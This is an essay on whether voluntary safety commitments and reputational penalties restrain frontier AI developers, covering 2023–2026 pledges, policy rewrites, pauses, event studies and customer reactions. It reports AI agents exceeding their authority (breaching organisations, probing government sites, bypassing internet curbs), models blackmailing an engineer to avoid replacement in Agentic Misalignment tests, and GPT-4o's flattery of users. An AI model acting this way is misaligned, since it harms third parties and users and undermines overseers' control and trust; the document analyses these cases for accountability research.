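The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people try to make the models misbehave. It also commits them to protecting their models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report faults, and publishing safety reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope".

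Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose models were always slightly behind the best could therefore release one after another without having to report on any of them. The September signatories accepted a stricter version, which compared a new model with the company's own best model.

Anyone could check whether a safety report existed, but it was much harder to check whether a company had a programme for detecting thieves among its staff. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story run by PBS, already noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

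Nobody took on that job officially, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did a version of it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

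The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. xAI never signed. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its promises without disclosing it would score badly, and secrecy is reasonable for some security measures. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the companies that scored well may already have been doing what they promised before they promised it.

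All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, because describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments. OpenAI had the top score but failed the question on reporting its models' limitations. Companies disclosed most readily what buyers would have noticed anyway, as the theory of credence qualities would predict.

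### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies made a bolder promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations, this time including xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. In the extreme case, they would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, AGORA's archived copy).

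This promise doesn't mention rivals, so a signatory that couldn't bring a risk below its threshold would have to stop even if everyone else carried on. But the promise is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. A company may also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

Whether the companies met their deadline was easier to check. The UK government announced that they would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, which made the deadline 10 February 2025, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. Soon afterwards, a campaign group, The Midas Project (2025), found that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

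Companies that failed to keep part of the promise didn't necessarily ignore it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from Meta and xAI, as well as Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver and G42. A deadline and a public list seem to have led many companies to put something in writing, which the vaguer White House promises did not. They had less effect on the content. xAI's document of February 2025 was a draft, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported that May, in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, that xAI had missed that deadline. xAI published the revised version in August.

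### Models without safety reports

Safety commitments faced a more serious test when developers had new models to sell. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published no safety report until some weeks later, a gap TechCrunch covered in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*. Google defended the delay by saying the release was experimental. But the public could already use the model, and a report published weeks after a launch can't help anyone decide beforehand whether the launch is wise.

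OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. The company said it didn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*. That may be a valid answer under the White House wording, which covered only models beyond the industry's frontier. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it advertised as the most intelligent model in the world, and it published the model's safety documentation in August.

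These cases show that promises to produce reports give way first, though they don't show that the models were dangerous, or even that the developers hadn't tested them. A report takes staff time in the weeks when the company most wants to launch, and few customers will wait for it. In each case the company could also argue that it hadn't breached its commitment. A reputational bond works badly if outsiders have to argue about what counts as a breach before they can blame the company.

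### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with a matching clause. Before relaxing a safeguard under this clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

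Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It added that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

There is a decent argument for matching clauses. If a careless rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, the careful developer's restraint no longer prevents much harm, and the developer loses customers to that rival. A matching clause reduces what Askell and colleagues call the developer's exposure, so the developer may be willing to promise more. The clause can also work as a threat. Fernández Domingos and Han built a theoretical version of their game with four strategies, one of which starts with Safe and then copies the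 rival's last move. When the maximum risk was 90%, this was the only strategy that was an equilibrium when both players used it.

Copying a rival's moves works only if players can see them, and the players in the experiment saw every one. A developer sees its rival's product but not necessarily the safeguards behind it, and it has a commercial reason to assume they are weak. If it wrongly concludes that the rival has been careless and relaxes its own rules, the rival can then invoke its own clause in good faith. OpenAI's condition that it must confirm the facts is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are confirmed.

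A matching clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. The clause then allows the other three to drop to just above 3, and each can still truthfully say that it is more careful than the fourth.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and regular reports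 on risk.

This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader who knows how far ahead it is. Its safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so for a given level of enmity, it is more careful the further ahead it is. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead likewise applies only when pausing would require little sacrifice. That may be an honest description of how any developer would behave. But a reputational bond is supposed to change that behavior, and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a sacrifice that it no longer promises to make.

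### What developers gave up in 2026

Signing or rewriting a safety policy doesn't by itself require a developer to give anything up. A pause is better evidence that a commitment will hold, because the developer loses time while its rivals keep working. Frontier developers paused several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and it matters in each case whether they acted before or after somebody exposed a problem.

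After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The attack was already public by then, as Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The setback to OpenAI was real but limited, as it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September.

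Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

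Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the breaches itself, but it did so two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public and more than three months after the earliest breach may have happened. Taking months to notice or disclose a breach is not reassuring to people who rely on developers to report their own mistakes.

In September OpenAI disclosed further incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their limits, and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This pause was much broader than the one in August and had no end date. OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. News agencies disagree about the cause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to incidents over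 the summer. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an incident during training on 20 September. If the second account is right, OpenAI acted very quickly, stopping within days of a problem in its own systems.

The best evidence that developers are careful is OpenAI's decision in late September to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted before the model could harm any customers, and it gave up a release planned for October.

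Even so, this is weaker evidence for the reputational bond than it looks. By late September OpenAI had been in the news for months over exactly this kind of failure, so another incident would have hurt it far more than usual. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, because customers will notice when it meddles with their files. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had shelved a model over a danger its customers would never have seen, but no act in this list clearly meets that standard.

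Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after most of these incidents. He proposed three steps: embedding evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

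The essay required little sacrifice from Anthropic. It committed the company to admitting evaluators but not to slowing down alone, which is consistent with the policy it had adopted in February. The essay's main value may be its effect on trust, as defined in the game. If each chief executive has said publicly that he would slow down if the others did, each has somewhat better reason to expect the others to do so. Zuckerberg's reply limits this effect, because one developer that keeps racing can be enough to keep the rest racing.

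### Broken promises or planned revisions

The rewritten policies can be read as broken promises. The developers gained goodwill from their pledges when stopping was a distant prospect, and changed the terms once stopping might have set them back. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on being the company that would pause. Customers and employees who chose it for that reason in 2023 have lost what they were promised.

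The alternative reading is that nobody ever intended these rules to be final. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2024, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, that companies should make commitments of this kind early and voluntarily, while the science was still rough, and improve them with experience. Waiting until everybody agreed on the right thresholds could mean waiting until after a disaster. On this view, a policy that never changed would be a bad sign, because it would mean that the company had learned nothing. The Seoul text also expects revisions. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.)

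Both readings have some merit, and the direction of a change helps to tell them apart. A company that is learning from experience should sometimes find that its old rules were too lax. It should also be able to explain what it learned about safety, for example that its test for a risk gave too many false alarms. That competitors aren't pausing is a fact about the market, and everybody already knew it in 2023. By these standards, Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge looks more like a retreat than a refinement, even though Anthropic made the change openly and offered more regular reporting in exchange.

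Still, a developer's written policy doesn't reliably predict its conduct, in either direction. OpenAI topped the White House scores and then released GPT-4.1 without a report. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and that summer it paused some of its training. The pauses of 2026 followed incidents that were public or soon would be, whereas in 2025 developers fell short of their promises when nothing had visibly gone wrong. Public exposure, or the prospect of it, seems to have slowed developers more than any commitment they had signed.

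### Signs that a commitment is weakening

Some changes are visible to anyone who compares one version of a policy with the next:

- **Vaguer thresholds.** A developer replaces a specific test result that would trigger a safeguard with a general judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. It is then much harder for anybody to show that the developer has crossed the line.
- **New conditions about rivals.** A matching clause is the obvious case. A promise to pause only when ahead has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. A clause is less worrying if it requires the developer to announce when it uses it, as OpenAI's does.
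- **Missed dates.** Anyone can check a date without access to the company, which is why xAI's late framework and Google's late report were so easy to spot. A developer that misses a date it chose for itself may not be doing better on the promises that nobody can check.
- **Quiet edits.** Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company's list of changes to its framework in April 2025 left one out: it had narrowed its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are versions that somebody has trained further for a particular purpose.
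- **Changes just before a rule would apply.** In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. About a week later, it announced that the standard was in force for a new model. The narrower rule may well have been the more sensible one, but a developer that discovers this a week before the deadline shouldn't expect outsiders to take its word for it.

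## Whether customers, investors and staff punish careless developers

A developer that quietly edits its safety policy suffers no penalty unless somebody it depends on reacts. In older industries, a company's losses after its misconduct came to light depended heavily on whom it had harmed.

### How economists measure a reputational penalty

The standard method is the event study. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn in future, so if the price drops when misconduct comes to light, the drop is an estimate of what the misconduct will cost. The calculation has four steps:

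1. Look at a period before the news to see how the company's shares normally move with the stock market.
2. Use this to predict how the shares should have moved on the day of the news.
3. Subtract the predicted change from the actual one. The result is the abnormal return, and multiplying it by the company's value gives the total loss.
4. Subtract the fines, damages and repair costs that investors expect the company to pay. What remains is the reputational penalty.

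Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its shares normally move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. A newspaper reveals that the company faked its safety records. The market falls 0.5% that day, so the shares should have fallen 0.6%, but they fall 4.6%. The abnormal return is −4%, or a loss of $4 billion. If investors expect $1 billion in fines and damages and $0.5 billion in repairs, the remaining $2.5 billion is the reputational penalty.

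The reputational penalty is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. If investors actually expected $2 billion in fines and damages, the reputational penalty was only $1.5 billion. The remainder also includes the effect of anything else the news changed, such as the chance of stricter regulation.

A single event proves little. If a share price typically moves 2% a day for no particular reason, a 2% fall on the day of a scandal may be chance. Averaging over 34 scandals shrinks the typical chance movement to about 0.3%, so researchers look for dozens of cases.

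### Fraud, pollution and plane crashes

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that US authorities brought against companies for misstating their accounts from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected prices that the false accounts had inflated, and another 9% reflected expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

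For every dollar that false accounts had added to its value, an exposed company lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation and $0.36 was legal penalties. If a company keeps the extra dollar when nobody finds out, legal penalties alone would deter cheating only if the chance of exposure were above about 74%. Including the reputational loss lowers that threshold to about 25%. Karpoff and colleagues had no firm figure for the actual chance of exposure, since they saw only the companies that got caught.

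By contrast, companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as their legal penalties would explain, according to Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The figures below come from a summary of the paper, under the same title, by the investment firm Mirova. Across 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, share prices fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but shareholders lost only 0.62%, which leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. When the analysis left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss might have been reputational, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

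An earlier working paper by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), offers a possible explanation for why the two results differ. It gives the hypothetical example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they can't take their business elsewhere because they don't buy electroplating. The company's customers could, but the dumping doesn't make the products they buy any worse. By contrast, investors who have been deceived by a company can punish it when it has to return to them for money.

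*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result, then repeated the study with more recent cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average, even though customers could punish a polluter out of conscience and people have become more vocal about the environment since 2000.

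This weakens the case that reputation will protect the public from AI. A developer that skips testing whether its model can help people make biological weapons is in much the same position as the electroplating company.

Reputation is more likely to keep airlines careful, because the victims of a crash are mostly customers and nobody can overlook it. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared 34 crashes that involved pilot error with 22 in which the airline wasn't at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two. Higher insurance premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the loss. The shares fell about half as much when the airline wasn't at fault, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that investors distinguished between the two kinds of crash.

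Airline passengers soon returned after crashes. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 13 crashes that happened after the US government deregulated air fares. They estimated that an airline lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic after a crash, mostly within two months, but the estimate was barely statistically significant. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 in the next two weeks avoided it, but bookings were nearly back to normal within eight weeks.

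Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that even the fall in share prices after a crash makes airlines safer. They attribute the fall to investors trading for short-term gain, and conclude that it gives airlines no direct motive to improve. That may go too far, since managers dislike falling share prices whatever the cause. Still, if a fatal crash costs an airline only about 2% of its value, investors seem unlikely to punish an AI developer heavily for skipping a test when no one has been hurt yet.

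### Faults that users notice, and faults they enjoy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The fault was easy to see, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

But the users' judgement was less consistent than the episode suggests. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off. It released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial seemed to like it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o that August, so many customers complained that it soon restored the model for paying users. Customers are unlikely to punish a developer for a fault they enjoy, though those who complained may have missed the model's warmth or writing style rather than its flattery.

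ChatGPT's audience kept growing throughout 2025, but the flattery may still have driven some users away. Demand for chatbots was growing so fast that a loss of a few million users could easily have gone unnoticed.

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images, which spread on Musk's social network X. The victims were mostly not Grok's customers, and the users who made the images got what they asked for. Most of the pressure came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature in January.

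That same month xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors negotiate a round of that size over months, so most of them had probably decided to invest before the scandal, and the raise is only weak evidence that they didn't care about the images. A better test would be whether xAI raised less, or on worse terms, than it had expected in December.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best data on customers come from a dispute about military AI. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February 2026. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

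Customers reacted immediately. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on the Saturday as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

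The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but many people use ChatGPT for work and would have used it less at the weekend anyway. Compared with the previous week, the number was down by only 2%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times the size of Claude's, so a small loss for OpenAI could be a large gain for Anthropic. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

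Several other things could explain part of the movement:

- **Earlier anger at OpenAI.** The QuitGPT boycott began in early February, before the Pentagon deal, as Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* recounts. Its organisers were objecting to political donations.
- **Claude's existing growth.** Claude ranked 124th among free iPhone apps in the US on 28 January. By 22 February, it had only a little over 20 places left to climb. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month.
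- **Interest in AI generally.** US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9% over the same days, compared with a usual daily average of 2%.
- **Politics.** President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Some people may have downloaded Claude to annoy him, without any view on autonomous weapons.

The boycott's size is uncertain too. The organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription. They later claimed 2.5 million supporters, but that figure included people who had only shared the news on social media (FOX 13 News, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). If all 700,000 had been subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. That is close to the $200 million value that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026)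 gives for OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

Receipts would be better evidence than pledges or deleted apps, because people can delete an app and keep paying for it. YipitData used receipts to study people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, but warned that its results couldn't show that Claude caused anyone to leave ChatGPT.

After the boycott and backlash over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" the deal and announced that OpenAI would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This is the clearest case so far of public anger changing what a frontier developer does.

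The episode is weaker evidence that customers would punish carelessness. The dispute took no technical knowledge to understand, and both companies had announced their positions publicly. A skipped safety test is harder to understand and less public. Customers also may not have been judging the substance closely, because Axios also reported that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI seems to have suffered largely for appearing to profit from a rival's stand.

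### What business customers want

Business customers pay more than consumers and can afford to investigate a supplier. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, companies that changed AI models gave security and safety as a reason slightly more often (46%) than price (44%) or performance (42%). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that result. "Security and safety" is also a broad category. A bank worried about leaks of its own data would choose it, even if the bank had never considered biological weapons.

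Menlo's survey the following year suggested that customers rarely leave. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Those who stayed may have been satisfied, or may have found it too much trouble to rebuild their products around another company's model.

A more informative survey would ask buyers to choose between pairs of models that differed in price, capability and whether an independent auditor had checked them for dangers to third parties. Researchers could then calculate how much extra buyers would pay for the audit, as an estimate of the part of the quality premium that protects third parties.

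Some large customers have begun to organise. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, started contacting other companies in July 2026 about expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group that JPMorgan helped found. The effort covers more than 40 companies, including banks, airlines and water utilities, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. The companies plan to share information about AI's risks and work with the government on safeguards.

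These companies are unusual because they are potential victims as well as customers. Hackers could attack a bank with the same model it buys for its programmers. Dimon compared access to Anthropic's Mythos model to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals". Unlike the fishermen downstream, a bank can take its business elsewhere, so the usual argument that third-party harm goes unpunished doesn't fully apply.

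A second group, America's AI Deployer Council, launched on 19 November 2026. Its seven members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) describes one of their complaints, that AI developers must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. If the council gets this changed, its members will learn of some faults they can't discover by using the product. They could also share the cost of investigating a developer, which few customers would pay alone.

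But so far the council has asked for influence over policy, and its members have given no sign that they will refuse to buy from a careless developer. Their interests may even conflict with safety. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that shutting down a model abruptly after an incident could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. That's a reasonable concern, but it also means that the customers who depend most on a model may be the most reluctant to have it withdrawn.

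### Investors and the incidents of 2026

The disclosures of July to September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, would suit an event study if either company's shares had been listed. Google, Meta and SpaceX were listed, but they weren't responsible for those incidents.

Revenue growth is a poor measure of whether customers punish careless developers, because it doesn't show how much revenue would have grown without the incidents. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, according to Mowshowitz. If it would otherwise have grown by 60%, the incidents cost the company about $1.7 billion that quarter, but if it would have grown by 45% anyway, they cost it nothing.

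Mowshowitz considers 45% disappointing for Anthropic, but he blames weaker models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and problems with how one Claude model retains customers' data. Some people also claim that business is slower in the summer. He thinks Anthropic lost ground that quarter to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If so, any penalty for that attack was too small to outweigh the advantage of a better product.

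A sound test would track the same customers' spending before and after a disclosure, compare it with spending at developers that had disclosed nothing, and account for new models and price changes in those weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic are bad comparisons for each other in this period because both had incidents. A researcher could instead compare customers of the same developer. If customers left because of safety, companies that let AI agents into their own networks should have cut spending more than companies that used the same model to write advertisements.

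To find out whether harm to third parties matters, the researcher would also need two incidents with similar publicity, one that hurt customers and one that hurt only third parties. There may not yet be enough AI incidents for this comparison. Even if the researcher used share prices, a handful of cases would probably be too few to detect a penalty as small as the one for airline crashes.

Investors can also punish a developer by refusing to fund it. Anthropic is in a strong position, since Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion in hand out of $141 billion raised, and its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026. But its commitments for computing power are several times larger than its cash in hand, so it may still need investors' goodwill later.

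Listing its shares could strengthen Anthropic's reputational bond in one respect. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business truthfully. If it told investors that it had run a safety test when it hadn't, it would be deceiving them, as the companies with false accounts did, and they might punish it for lying even if they were indifferent to the danger. The penalty would probably be smaller than 38%, though, because a false claim about a test has less bearing on a company's profits than false accounts do.

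### Whether staff leave

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon deal.

Individual resignations like these can embarrass a company, but they don't show whether staff leave careless developers more often. A 2025 report on technology workers by the investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way.

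Anthropic's staff retention is consistent with employees preferring a company they consider careful. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, and its employees had reason to expect their shares to become much more valuable. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without making safety so central to its image. Stronger evidence would be safety researchers leaving at a higher rate than their colleagues after an incident, or candidates with offers from two developers accepting less money to work at the more careful one.

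Staff can put pressure on a company when they agree. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. The employees may have thought the board had treated him unfairly, but they also owned shares in OpenAI and expected a chance to sell some of them. The people best placed to punish a developer for carelessness therefore also lose money if its value falls.

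Resignations can also make a developer less careful. If the employees who worry most about safety leave, nobody may be left to object to the next shortcut. Their expertise then benefits their new employer, while the developer they left keeps building frontier models without it.

### When governments punish caution

Anthropic lost a contract in its dispute with the Pentagon. President Trump also said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

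Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that sells to the government might have good reason to avoid Claude even if it admired Anthropic's position. The designation therefore reverses the usual reputational penalty, because the developer loses business for keeping a promise.

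The bond condition shows how much this matters. Suppose that keeping a safety promise brings a government penalty of G a year, and that the developer can avoid the penalty by secretly breaking the promise. A careful developer's yearly profit falls from p − cH to p − cH − G, while the yearly gain from carelessness rises from cH − cL to cH − cL + G. The condition becomes

p − cH ≥ (r/q)(cH − cL) + G(1 + r/q)

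With an interest rate of 10% and a 10% chance of exposure, every extra dollar of government penalty raises the required premium by two dollars, one to pay the penalty and one to offset the greater temptation to cheat. In the earlier example, where carelessness saved $20 million a year, a $10 million penalty would raise the required premium from $20 million to $40 million.

The government punished Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models, not for testing them thoroughly, and refusing a customer's order is more provocative than delaying a release. But developers can't be sure which safety positions a future administration will dislike, so they may prefer to promise less.

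## How outsiders can tell careful developers from careless ones

Customers, investors and staff can reward a developer for keeping its promises only if they can tell that it has kept them. The developer's own assurances aren't enough, because a careless developer can publish the same words just as easily. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a claim is believable only if the person making it does something that would be harder for a dishonest person than for an honest one.

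Letting in an inspector can work this way. Suppose a developer gains 50 if outsiders believe it is careful, and hosting an inspector costs it 10 in staff time. A careful developer comes out 40 ahead. A careless one runs a risk, d, that the inspector discovers its carelessness and publishes it. It then gains no trust and loses a further 100, so on average it can expect

50(1 − d) − 10 − 100d = 40 − 150d

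If d is above about 27%, the result is negative and a careless developer will keep inspectors out. Outsiders can then infer something from who lets them in. If d is only 10%, the careless developer comes out 25 ahead and invites an inspector too, so the invitation proves nothing. A developer that restricts what an inspector may see or print lowers d, and even a careful developer that does this gives outsiders less reason to believe it. (A higher chance of exposure also lowers the quality premium that the bond condition requires.)

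Outsiders can draw on what developers publish about themselves, on grades from outside organisations, and on inspectors who work inside the companies.

### What a system card can show

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually describes how well the model performs at dangerous tasks, whether it has reached a threshold in the developer's safety framework, how it responds to harmful requests and what safeguards the developer has added.

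In the card for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that neither of the new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested the models' everyday safety at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. It tested their abilities at the highest setting, to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a developer that wanted flattering results could test safety at the highest setting and abilities at the lowest, and few readers would notice.

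A card is most useful when it makes claims that somebody could prove wrong. Developers can avoid making such claims by being vague. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models said that they were trained on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet and material from partners and users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, scored this description zero for explaining how OpenAI acquired the data.

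Even a precise claim may be impossible to check. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that external testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking attempt they had verified. But the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the claim was true.

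### Why honesty can look like carelessness

Suppose two developers' models each have ten serious faults. One developer tests thoroughly and finds, fixes and publishes eight. The other finds, fixes and publishes one. Anyone who judges the models by their published faults will think the first is eight times as bad, though it has two faults left and the second has nine.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described an artificial test in which the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and headlines about AI blackmail followed. A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which reported similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1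 and xAI's Grok 3 did so 80% of the time. The earlier headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had looked for the behaviour and reported it.

Counts of incidents have the same weakness. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number may be alarming, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lost control of its models more often than its rivals did. Comparing them would require a count for each rival by somebody who had looked equally hard.

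In theory, sellers shouldn't benefit from withholding evidence about their products. Paul Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if buyers know a seller has such evidence, they will assume the worst when it says nothing. The seller with the best evidence publishes it to stand out. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are not the best, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

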